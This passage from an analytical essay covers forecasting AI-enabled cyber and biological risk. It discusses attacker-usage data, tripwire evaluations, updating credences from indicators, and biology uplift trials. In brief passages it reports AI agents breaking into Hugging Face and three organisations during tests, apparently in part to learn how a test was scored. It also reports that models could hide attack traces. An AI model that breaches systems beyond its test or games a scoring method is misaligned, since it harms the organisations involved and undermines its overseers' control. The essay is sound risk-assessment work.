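### What real attackers do with AI

Threat-intelligence reports describe what real attackers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, the skill that AISI's ranges test most directly.

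The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have been using AI for more dangerous work, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic's own rating adds together scores for the attacker, the model's contribution and the impact, and it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Because Anthropic chose accounts it had detailed information about, the 832 accounts may not be typical of those it banned, let alone of attackers in general.

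The number of techniques an attacker uses can be a misleading measure of risk. The attacker behind the largely automated intrusions of November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. This attacker was unusual for having built software that let the AI link the steps together by itself, which a count of techniques doesn't show.

The finding that few attackers used AI inside networks fits Joshua Saxe's argument in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*. Saxe was responding to predictions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding weaknesses in software, would cause a huge increase in attacks. He argues that most attackers can already get what they want with simple phishing, reused passwords and well-known weaknesses, so a machine that produces more exploits (methods of taking advantage of a weakness) won't change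 much. He adds that convincing chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes are almost free, but the flood of fraud and misinformation people predicted from them hasn't happened.

A reader of Saxe's essay replied that it has, citing FBI figures that put losses from internet crime at $4.2 billion in 2020 and $20.9 billion in 2025. But he describes the growth as fairly consistent since 2020, and ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. If AI were responsible for much of the rise, we would expect losses to have grown faster after ChatGPT's release.

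An argument that Rodriguez and colleagues published before Saxe's essay is a better reply to it. They think the main danger is that AI will sharply reduce the time and expertise needed for some stages of an attack. Finding a previously unknown weakness, for example, can take an expert months. Criminals may use phishing because it takes less effort than the alternatives, and they could change their methods if the alternatives became easy too. Saxe is probably right about what attackers needed when other methods were harder, but we can't infer from that what they will do if AI makes those methods easier.

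Given this disagreement, a good indicator is whether criminal groups that used to rely on phishing and stolen passwords start using previously unknown weaknesses. This should stay rare even as models improve if Saxe is right, but become common if falling costs matter more. The number of weaknesses a new model finds is a much worse indicator, because both sides expect it to rise.

### Losing sight of attackers

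Anthropic was able to study those 832 accounts because they used its hosted models, which run on the company's own computers and leave a record of every request. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes such records as the clearest evidence of how attackers use AI, but argues that they may not stay useful for long. Attackers have reason to leave hosted models if downloadable ones become about as cost-effective, if safeguards block too much of their work, or if they don't need the best models. They can also split an attack between several companies' models, so no company sees all of it.

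The other sources have gaps too. Criminals discuss AI on underground forums, but the most skilled attackers rarely do, and much of the talk is uninformed. Investigators can examine the traces an attacker leaves, but it is hard to tell from them whether AI was involved, and AI may become better at hiding them. Victims report only about 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement, according to a US Justice Department figure that the essay cites.

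This makes a lack of reports hard to interpret. If Anthropic bans half as many malicious accounts next year, attackers may have lost interest in AI, or they may have moved to models that nobody monitors. Both explanations are plausible, so the fall should hardly change anyone's credence. The same problem affects the running judgement, which requires someone to attribute most of the technical steps to AI agents. As attackers move to downloadable models, a "no" will become weaker evidence that no such attack took place.

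Evidence may not become much harder to get, since investigators will have more cases to study if AI-enabled attacks become more common. The essay also suggests honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers so that defenders can observe them. These would work whether or not the attacker used a hosted model.

### Losses, and break-ins that nobody ordered

Recorded incidents and losses are the most direct evidence of harm, and they can keep rising as the harm grows. But they come too late to warn of the first disaster, and a year's total can depend on one event. Karnofsky cites an estimate that the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused $10 billion in damage, and notes that many years have had no attack on that scale. A year without such an attack is therefore weak evidence that the danger is low. High losses may also have nothing to do with AI, as was the case with NotPetya.

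Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 were not deliberate attacks. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 agents took part, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

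These incidents show that agents can get into real companies, which tests on a cyber range cannot show. They are also evidence of how well AI companies control their own systems. They are much weaker evidence about criminals, because the developers supplied the models and computing power, and no person chose the victims. A deliberate attack, such as the campaign against more than 100 websites, is better evidence that someone can obtain a capable model and wants to misuse it, but that attacker spent only about $5,000, so the campaign is worse evidence of the most that AI could do.

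The running judgement allowed any attacker, so a company's test that went wrong and caused over $1 billion in damage could have counted. The researcher now adds that a person or group must have intended the attack.

### Tripwires and the hardest practical tests

Karnofsky approaches the choice of evidence from the side of action. A tripwire capability is a capability threshold that calls for strong and possibly costly precautions. He wants each tripwire to meet five criteria:

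- It is connected to a plausible way of causing harm.
- The precautions would be hard to put in place, since otherwise there is no need to wait for a tripwire.
- Without them, the damage could be very high, with a substantial chance of more than $10 billion or at least a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion.
- Its description is clear enough to guide the design of a test.
- It might emerge fairly soon.

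Two of his six proposed tripwires are about cyberattacks. One is the ability to raise a moderately resourced state's technical hacking to the level of the best intelligence services. The other is the ability to dramatically speed up the discovery or use of valuable new weaknesses. He admits the case for very high damage is probably weaker for these two than for some others, such as helping a non-expert to make and release a biological weapon.

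He pairs each tripwire with a limit evaluation, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For state hacking, experts like those a moderately resourced state employs would use the model to attack consenting organisations. The attacks would be as difficult as those the best intelligence services have carried out, but the experts would take no sensitive information and would tell the organisations how they got in. For biology, an amateur would use the model's advice to complete a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon.

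Limit evaluations are slow and expensive, but they make cheaper tests easier to interpret. If a cheaper test measures something a model must be able to do to pass the limit evaluation, failing it is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A model that passes should get a harder test. If a model passes the limit evaluation, there is no harder test to give it. It might still lack the dangerous ability, but Karnofsky thinks developers should act as though there is a strong possibility that it has it.

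Developers use a tripwire to decide when to act, but the researcher wants to know what to believe, so the limit evaluation is the useful part for her. Zero Energy was a less demanding test than that because, unlike a real organisation that agreed to take part, it had no staff trying to stop the attack.

### An indicator for the running example

The researcher wants an indicator that will be settled before her period starts on 1 July 2027. In her first draft, an independent evaluator reports by 30 June 2027 that an openly available model completes a defended multi-stage range in at least half of runs.

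On a loose reading, this has already happened. AISI is independent of the developers, the public can use a version of GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy had automated defences, and the model completed every run that finished. But AISI switched off the model's safeguards, so the public can't use the version that it tested. And nobody was defending the network while the model attacked it. The researcher therefore replaces both of the vague words:

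> By 30 June 2027, an independent evaluator reports that a model with downloadable weights has completed a multi-stage cyber range in at least half of ten or more runs, against defenders who respond during the attack.

The defenders can be people or an AI system. Zero Energy doesn't meet this version, because the Astra models' weights aren't downloadable and nobody was responding. If the researcher later learns of a qualifying report that predates the indicator, she will discard the indicator and choose another.

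The new wording also ties the test more closely to attackers, because downloadable models are the ones criminals can use without safeguards or monitoring. The timing is uncertain enough for the test to be informative. Haigh expects such models to catch up with the Astra models sometime in 2027, and defenders who respond would make the task harder.

The minimum of ten runs is a compromise. A model with a true success rate of 30% would complete at least half of ten runs about 15% of the time, and at least half of 20 runs about 5% of the time. But the AISI results above came from 10 to 12 runs each, so a minimum of 20 might exclude the only relevant test.

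Evaluators also might not run such a test. They would have to build a range with active defenders and try a downloadable model on it within a few months. If they don't, she can infer almost nothing from the lack of a report about what the models can do. She therefore allows three results: "yes" if a model passes, "no" if an evaluator runs the test and no model passes, and "untested", which leaves her credence at 4%.

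## Setting in advance how far each result should move the estimate

The researcher's indicator has three possible results, and she has already decided that "untested" would leave her credence at 4%. Before an evaluator publishes, she still needs to decide how far a "yes" or a "no" would move it, so that she can't fit the numbers to the view she already holds.

She can do this with a table that lists the possible results, the probability of each, and the credence she would hold after each. She then checks that the average of these credences, weighted by probability, equals her credence today. She thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will run a suitable test by 30 June 2027. If someone does, she thinks a downloadable model is as likely to pass as to fail, although this depends on how quickly such models improve, which is hard to forecast.

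| Result by 30 June 2027 | Probability | Credence afterwards | Probability × credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 6% | 1.8% |
| No | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Untested | 40% | 4% | 1.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.0% |

The total is 4%, so her figures are consistent. If she had instead written 10% for a "yes" and 3% for a "no", the total would have been 5.5%, and she would have had to change at least one figure. She might decide that a model has only a one-in-seven chance of passing, that a pass should raise her estimate by less, or that her current estimate should be higher than 4%.

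The table also shows how strong she thinks the evidence would be. In 10,000 possible futures where an evaluator runs the test, a model would pass in 5,000, and 300 of those (6%) would contain the attack. It would fail in the other 5,000, and 100 of those (2%) would contain the attack. A model would therefore pass in 300 of the 400 futures with an attack (75%) and in 4,700 of the 9,600 without one (49%). The likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.49, or about 1.5, for a pass and 0.25/0.51, or about 0.5, for a failure.

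A pass would therefore be weak evidence, which seems right because the test doesn't measure whether criminals will use the model or how much damage they will do. A failure would be somewhat stronger evidence, even though each result moves her estimate by two percentage points, because a failure halves her odds while a pass multiplies them by only 1.5. If she doesn't believe that a pass would come first in three quarters of the futures with an attack, she should revise the table.

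### Why the average has to match

Let A be the attack and E a pass, and assume for simplicity that someone runs the test. The attack either follows a pass or follows a failure, so:

P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E)

Here P(A | E) means the probability of A if E is true. Subtracting P(A) from both sides gives:

0 = P(E) × [P(A | E) − P(A)] + P(not E) × [P(A | not E) − P(A)]

The right-hand side, the change she should expect on average, is zero. This rule is usually called conservation of expected evidence. If a pass would raise her credence, a failure must therefore lower it. People often break this rule by treating a success as alarming and a failure as "not yet". In a 2023 essay about how people's worries about AI change, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls hearing someone say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort.

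The direction of a change can be predictable under this rule, though people often assume it can't. Carlsmith's example is someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election and is about to read the result. She should be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise. But it can rise by only one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99, so the expected change is still zero. Similarly, if our researcher watched for something with a 10% chance of happening, she could plan to go to 13% if it happened and 3% if it didn't. She would then be 90% confident of becoming slightly less worried.

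People should usually expect to move towards what they already think is true. Someone with a credence of 4% thinks the attack probably won't happen, so she should expect her credence to drift down as the months pass without one. Carlsmith describes an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 8%. You are 80% sure that you will see no sign at the one-mile mark, which would raise that credence to 10%. You will therefore probably become more worried about dying, even though you think you probably won't die.

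Many moderate views about AI-enabled attacks are like this. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that downloadable models will become good enough to run a billion-dollar attack, and a 5% chance of such an attack if they do. His estimate of an attack is now 4%, and he should expect it to reach 5% as the models improve. That rise doesn't mean he was wrong before. But if the models improve as he expected and his estimate rises to 30%, he has either received other evidence or made a mistake earlier.

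### Being surprised by what you expected

Carlsmith thinks the second explanation is common. He noticed people becoming much more worried about AI whenever a company released a stronger model, including people who had expected it to be that strong. He writes about the risk that AI itself causes an existential catastrophe, but his arithmetic applies equally to deliberate attacks.

GPT-6 was still hypothetical when he wrote, and he imagines someone who is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If she met such a model, she would put the probability of catastrophe at 50%. If GPT-6 turned out to be less impressive, she would say 10%. Her credence now should be:

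0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is far away, and she finds it hard to take an abstract possibility seriously. When someone asks her to imagine a scary-smart GPT-6, she says 20% instead of 50%, so her overall estimate is 18%. She has averaged correctly this time, since 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% is 18%, but she has badly predicted what she will think if GPT-6 is scary-smart.

This could cost her money. Suppose she agrees now to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 is scary smart. The ticket pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. She expects to value it at $20 in that case, so the sale looks like a good deal. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, she values the ticket at $50 but has to sell it for $30.

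Carlsmith made this mistake himself. In 2021 he published estimates of 5% for the probability of catastrophe by 2070 and 65% for the probability that people would have built the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. If nearly all the risk comes from such systems, the two figures imply a probability of 5/65, or about 8%, once the systems exist. He then imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and realised that he would put the probability much higher than 8%. He abandoned the 5% soon after publishing it and more than doubled his estimate.

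The researcher can check her 6% in the same way. She should imagine reading that a model anyone can download has taken over a network while its defenders were trying to stop it, and ask what her credence would then be. If it would be 15%, and she would still go to 2% after a failure, her credence today should be 8.5%.

### A limit on how much a credence can be expected to grow

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely a large increase in credence can be. A coherent person gives at most a 1/x chance that her credence will ever grow x-fold, so she gives at most a 50% chance that it will double and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold.

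To prove this, let c be her credence today, and suppose she stops updating the first time her credence reaches x times c. Her final credence still averages c, because every update before she stops has an expected value of zero and there are none afterwards. Let q be the probability that she ever reaches x times c. Her final credence is at least x times c if she reaches it and at least zero otherwise, so c is at least q × x × c, which means that q is at most 1/x. This bound is a case of Ville's inequality, and it covers brief peaks as well as lasting changes.

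The same limit applied to the sceptics in FRI's search for cruxes. In the running example, a sceptic with a credence of 0.1% can assign at most a 2.5% chance to ever reaching the researcher's 4%, and at most a 0.5% chance to ever reaching her colleague's 20%. If he thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of coming round to the researcher's view by 2029, his credence should already be at least 0.4%.

Carlsmith discusses a sceptic who says he will keep his probability of catastrophe below 0.1% until the argument for it appears in a leading scientific journal. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of publication within some period, and that publication would take him above 1%, he should already be above 0.1%. The same limit applies to someone who is 99% sure that the attack will happen. Her credence in no attack is 1%, so she can give at most a 10% chance to that credence ever reaching 10%.

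### Checking a record of past credences

The researcher can also check whether she has been changing her mind too much, even if nobody can say what each piece of news should have meant. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for this that uses two quantities:

movement = the sum of (new credence − old credence)² over all updates

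uncertainty = credence × (1 − credence)

Uncertainty is greatest at a credence of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a coherent person's movement over any period must equal, on average, the fall in her uncertainty. If she keeps changing her mind, she should also be getting closer to an answer. For a single update from p to p′, a little algebra gives:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

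She knows p before the news arrives, and p − p′ averages zero by conservation of expected evidence, so the whole expression averages zero.

The researcher's plan passes this test. If someone runs the range test, her estimate moves by 0.02 either way, so her movement is 0.02² = 0.0004. Her uncertainty starts at 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. It rises to 0.0564 after a pass and falls to 0.0196 after a failure. The average of those is 0.0380, so her uncertainty falls by 0.0004 on average, which equals her movement.

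Now suppose she overreacts by counting the same evidence twice. She goes to 8.9% after a pass and 1.0% after a failure. Her average movement is now 0.0017, about four times as much as before, but her uncertainty rises by an average of 0.0071 instead of falling. The test detects overreaction because it produces too much movement for the fall in uncertainty, as does neglecting the base rate. Underreaction, and a strong enough habit of reading new evidence as confirmation of an old view, produce too little.

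Her uncertainty will be zero once the judgement is settled, so she should expect a total movement of 0.0384 before then. The range test would account for only about 1% of this, so she should not expect it to settle the judgement. If the attack came without warning, the jump from 4% to 100% would account for most of the rest.

Kwa uses the same mathematics in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* to argue that people should often make small changes. If a credence moves only in one-point steps, it takes an average of 2,500 steps to reach 0% or 100% from 50%, and an average of 384 from 4%. But commenters pointed out that these averages are misleading. Starting from 1%, the average is 99 steps, yet half the time the credence reaches zero on the first step. And if nearly all the evidence comes from the event itself, there may be hardly any small updates to make. So the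 researcher shouldn't aim for a particular number of updates.

The test needs a lot of data. Suppose alarming headlines repeatedly raise the researcher's estimate from 4% to 15%, and she returns to 4% each time. Each round trip adds 0.0242 to her movement and leaves her uncertainty where it started. Two round trips already exceed the total movement she should expect before the judgement is settled, but that could be bad luck. Augenblick and Rabin show that a coherent person's movement has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times her initial uncertainty, which would take this researcher 32 round trips. Showing that one person moves too little is even harder, because some kinds of evidence arrive in small pieces. The test also can't detect any error in an update that starts from exactly 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero.

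The test works much better on many forecasts together. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to predictions that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their predictions moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and people whose predictions moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large sports betting market, by contrast, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. An organisation that records its analysts' credences on dozens of questions could use the test to find out who overreacts.

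### Combining several indicators

The researcher will see more than one result before July 2027, and can use a Bayesian network to work out what they mean together. This is a diagram in which each variable, called a node, has a set of possible states, and arrows show which variables directly influence others. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When someone enters a result at one node, a program recalculates the probabilities at the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using such networks to judge when the cyber risk from AI has become intolerable. In its phishing example, the volume of AI-enabled phishing is a node with four states, whose probabilities could depend on which AI tools are available and how well current detection works.

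A network for the running example needs a node for whether downloadable models can carry out long intrusions against active defenders, which the researcher can't observe directly. Suppose she gives this a probability of 50%. One arrow runs from this ability to the range test, which a model passes with probability 5/6 if it has the ability and 1/6 if it doesn't. Another runs to the attack, which has a probability of 7% if the models have the ability and 1% if they don't. These invented figures reproduce her table exactly. A pass raises the probability of the ability to 5/6, so the probability of the attack becomes 5/6 × 7% + 1/6 × 1% = 6%. A failure lowers the probability of the ability to 1/6, which gives 2% for the attack.

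The network can also be used to reason backwards. If the attack happened, the probability that downloadable models had the ability would rise from 50% to 87.5%.

Now suppose that models pass several similar tests whose errors are independent of each other. The table compares the correct credence with the one she would reach by treating each pass as separate evidence about the attack and multiplying her odds by about 1.5 each time.

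| Tests passed | Credence from the network | Credence if each pass counts separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 75% |

All the tests bear on the chance of the attack by measuring the same underlying ability. Once she is sure that the models have it, she learns nothing new from another pass, and her estimate can never go above 7%. A person who counted ten correlated benchmarks as ten independent pieces of evidence would become fairly confident of an attack that remains very unlikely.

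Even the middle column is probably too high for real benchmarks, because tests often share their errors. Two evaluators might build their ranges from the same software, or solutions to both tests might have leaked into a model's training data. A model could then pass both because of the same flaw. In the extreme case, the second test adds no new information and she should stay at 6%.

To move her estimate much further, she needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose the 7% also depends on whether criminals will adopt these models for serious attacks. She thinks there is a 40% chance that they will, and puts the probability of the attack at 16% if they do and 1% if they don't. If she already knows that the models have the ability, clear evidence that criminals are adopting them would raise her estimate from 7% to 16%, which no number of additional benchmarks could do.

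Murray and colleagues faced similar problems when they modelled nine kinds of cyberattack as Bayesian networks. They sometimes left out the step of evading defences because the probabilities of other steps already reflected it. Multiplying separate probabilities can also understate an attacker's chance of success when the steps are correlated. Once an attacker has found a way to move from one machine to another, the same method may well work again. If each of five moves had an independent 50% chance of working, the attacker would complete all five about 3% of the time, but if one method had a 50% chance of working everywhere and otherwise worked nowhere, he would complete them half the time. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts for a single probability covering every use of a technique in an attack.

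A network's estimates depend on the numbers put into it, and data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* suggests treating an expert's opinion as a small set of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that AI agents do most of the work in 10% of intrusions, and she is about as confident as if she had seen 20 cases. Her opinion then counts as 2 cases out of 20. If investigators then find 12 such cases in 40 intrusions, the combined estimate is 14 out of 60, or 23%. The method is sensible, but the weight of 20 is a guess. Some of the evidence is also biased, since security companies can sell more protection if they overstate a threat. Nobody can check a network's estimates of catastrophes against a record of past ones.

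For one judgement and a handful of indicators, a hand-drawn diagram with arrows between them may be enough. The main benefit is that the researcher must check whether two results bear on the attack by the same route before she counts both.

### Whether a later self should obey the plan

The arithmetic so far assumes that the researcher should respect what she will think later. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen stated this assumption as a rule, known as the reflection principle. If you suppose that your later credence in a claim will be r, your credence in it now, on that supposition, should also be r:

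P(A | my later credence in A is r) = r

The principle is plausible when the later self has more evidence and reasons well, but it has clear exceptions. A person with a fear of flying knows that once he is on the plane he will think a crash much more likely, and Carlsmith agrees that he shouldn't raise his estimate beforehand. The same goes for someone who expects to be drunk or to have forgotten something important. If the researcher is about to join a company that sells protection against AI-enabled attacks, and she expects its culture to push her estimate to 20% within a year, that expectation gives her no reason to raise it to 20% today.

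Carlsmith accepts that deciding when to trust a later self takes judgement, but he generally trusts his own later self because it will have seen much more. He adds that someone who would defer to a more frightened later self should also defer to a calmer one, instead of assuming that it has become complacent.

A researcher may reasonably depart from the figure she planned if she knows more than whether the model passed. Suppose her table says 6% for a pass, and the model passes, but she learns from the report that the defenders were two trainees on their first day. Her 6% was an average over all the ways a model could pass. She might have expected half of passes to be unconvincing, leaving her at 4%, and half to be impressive, taking her to 8%. An estimate of 4% after an unconvincing pass is then consistent with the plan.

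This gives her some freedom, but she could easily abuse it. If she always finds a reason to end up below the planned figure, either her planned figures are too high or she is making excuses. She should therefore write down which detail justified each departure, and check over several indicators whether her departures go in both directions.

Sometimes the plan set in advance was bad. Carlsmith worries that people will cling to a low estimate because a large change would make their earlier selves look incoherent. If someone said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right, the limit on growth implies that they should have given at most a 1% chance to their estimate rising that far. They may have received very surprising evidence, but the 0.1% was more likely a poor estimate. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number. The limit is useful for choosing a credence today, and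 it would be perverse to use it to excuse keeping a wrong one.

### Results that nobody listed

The table covers every outcome of the range test, but the researcher will also learn about other things. A list of indicators written in June 2026 would probably not have included OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face during a test. Someone who replied to Kwa suggests that much of a person's credence about AI depends on unknown unknowns, which can't change it until someone discovers them.

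She can't say in advance what a surprise would mean, but she can reserve some probability for one. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that something she hasn't thought of will raise her estimate to 10% by next summer. That possibility contributes one percentage point to her current 4%. The other three points must come from the remaining 90% of cases, so her estimate in those cases should average about 3.3%. If that seems too low, she should either raise her estimate today or lower the probability she gave to an alarming surprise. She should also account for reassuring surprises, which are easier to forget because they seldom make headlines.

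The more general rules don't depend on her list, because the limit on growth applies whatever the evidence turns out to be and the Augenblick–Rabin test uses only her credences. Someone who is always surprised in the alarming direction, year after year, should have started with a higher estimate.

### Very small credences about unprecedented events

Readers may reasonably ask whether a figure such as 0.1% means anything when the event has never happened. Carlsmith imagines asking someone for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The person says one in 10^50, then changes the answer to one in 10^40. The stated probability has grown ten-billion-fold, but only because the person was making up numbers, not because they had received extraordinary evidence. Carlsmith thinks debates about AI risk are very different, but he warns against holding people too strictly to extreme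 figures.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* raises a more serious objection. Its author accepts that an event can have a meaningful probability without having happened before. We can calculate the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike because everyone agrees about orbits, and new observations move everyone towards the same answer. But two people with different theories of AI catastrophe may both have expected everything that has happened so far. The likelihood ratio between their theories is then close to 1, so their credences barely change. More evidence can even increase their disagreement. If a new model finds many unknown software weaknesses, one person may conclude that AI is escaping human control, while the other expects the shock to lead to regulation that makes everyone safer.

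This is a good argument about human extinction, but it is weaker for the running example. Cyberattacks have already caused more than $1 billion in damage, so only AI's share of the work would be new. The attack also depends on several things we can observe separately, such as what downloadable models can do and whether criminals use them. The judgement has a closing date, whereas no one could confirm a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential by watching for a limited time. The objection is stronger for a biological attack that kills millions, because there is no comparable record of such attacks and fewer of the steps are visible.

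The essay proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on an event that would have to precede the catastrophe, and on which way it should move both their estimates. The researcher can try this with the colleague whose credence is 20%. If he accepts her likelihood ratios, a pass would take him to about 28% and her to 6%, while a failure would take him to 11% and her to 2%. A pass would widen the gap between them from 16 points to 22, but both estimates would move in the same direction. A long enough run of independent results pointing the same way would bring both close to 0% or both close to 100%. If he replied that a pass would make him less worried, because defenders would finally take the danger seriously, they would have found a disagreement worth discussing before anyone runs the test.

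People with very low credences can give an upper bound instead of a precise figure. The sceptic could replace his 0.1% with "below 1%", which is easier to defend but still commits him to thinking there is less than a 10% chance that he will ever reach 10%, and less than a 50% chance that he will ever reach 2%. If he doesn't believe that, "below 1%" is too low.

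## Studies in which experts stated their updates in advance

The researcher's planned figures are invented, but some experts have made real plans of the same kind. Since its search for cruxes, FRI has published three studies that asked people for conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of a harm if a named result occurs. Two concern biology, and their forecasts can be compared with results that have since arrived. The third is about the losses and disasters that fast or slow AI progress would bring.

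### A test that a model had already passed

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how this would change in thirteen scenarios about what language models could do. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% in a scenario where, by early 2026, models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

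Most participants thought that models wouldn't match the best team of virologists until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the size of the increase prompted FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare models with the virologists. They found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025.

An expert who had given the median answers was now committed to an estimate of about 1.5%. The condition had been met a year early, which if anything should have worried him more. He could still have had a good reason to reject that estimate if, for example, he had assumed that a model with such a score would be about as useful in a laboratory as a virologist, and then learned that it wasn't. But he would have to say what he had learned, just as the researcher must when she departs from her plan. The fact that nothing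 terrible had followed o3's release wouldn't be a sufficient reason, because his forecast was about 2028.

Nobody appears to have asked the same 68 people whether their estimates had risen to 1.5%. The closest evidence comes from FRI's next survey, which it ran after publishing the o3 result. A different group of experts and superforecasters gave a median of 0.3% for a slightly broader event. This suggests that estimates may never have risen fivefold, but the second group might always have given lower answers than the first, and some of its members may not have heard about the test.

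FRI also asked how far safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% with two sets of measures in place. The measures would therefore remove about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline. The first was a law in major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The second was a requirement that developers keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round safeguards). Because the 0.4% estimate assumes private weights, it is of little use for a world in which people can download models only months behind the best.

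The experts also gave a lower median risk for half of non-experts being able to make a virus (1.25%) than for a high score on a written test (1.5%). This is odd, because most people who compared the two scenarios directly would probably find the first more alarming. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, since neither condition implies the other, and with only 46 experts the difference may be noise.

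### A trial in which models helped less than expected

In summer 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit, tested whether models with such high scores could help beginners in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group, of 76, could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers turned off.

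The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on low-risk tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus. They had equipment and materials, but no one taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 novices with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with models making novices much less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

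Other measures looked better for the models. The group with access to models did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

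The trial was less sensitive than its designers had hoped because so few people succeeded. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore find no significant difference 64% of the time if models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they made no difference. The likelihood ratio is about 0.67 (64/95), so the lack of a significant difference is, on its own, weak evidence against a doubling.

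Models helped novices far more with work at a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology questions, and those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that nobody can learn from text. Hong and colleagues found some support for this, since both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

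*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that bad advice from the models also limited the uplift. The analysts reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group as choosing correctly at one planning step, but the review found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 completed the task (41%). If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed it. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. But the 2026 models that the analysts tried no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

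Nobody appears to have published such a trial with 2026 models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* includes a commitment to repeat the study. Luca Righetti, who helped run it, argues in an essay for METR (2026) that trials like this should be run every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran.

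### Whether the forecasters did what they had planned

Before anyone knew the results, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports an overall median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while the virologists gave 30% and 40%. The groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, so this is only modest evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

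If the true success rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecasters therefore had overwhelming reason to abandon that figure, but much less reason to conclude that models don't help at all.

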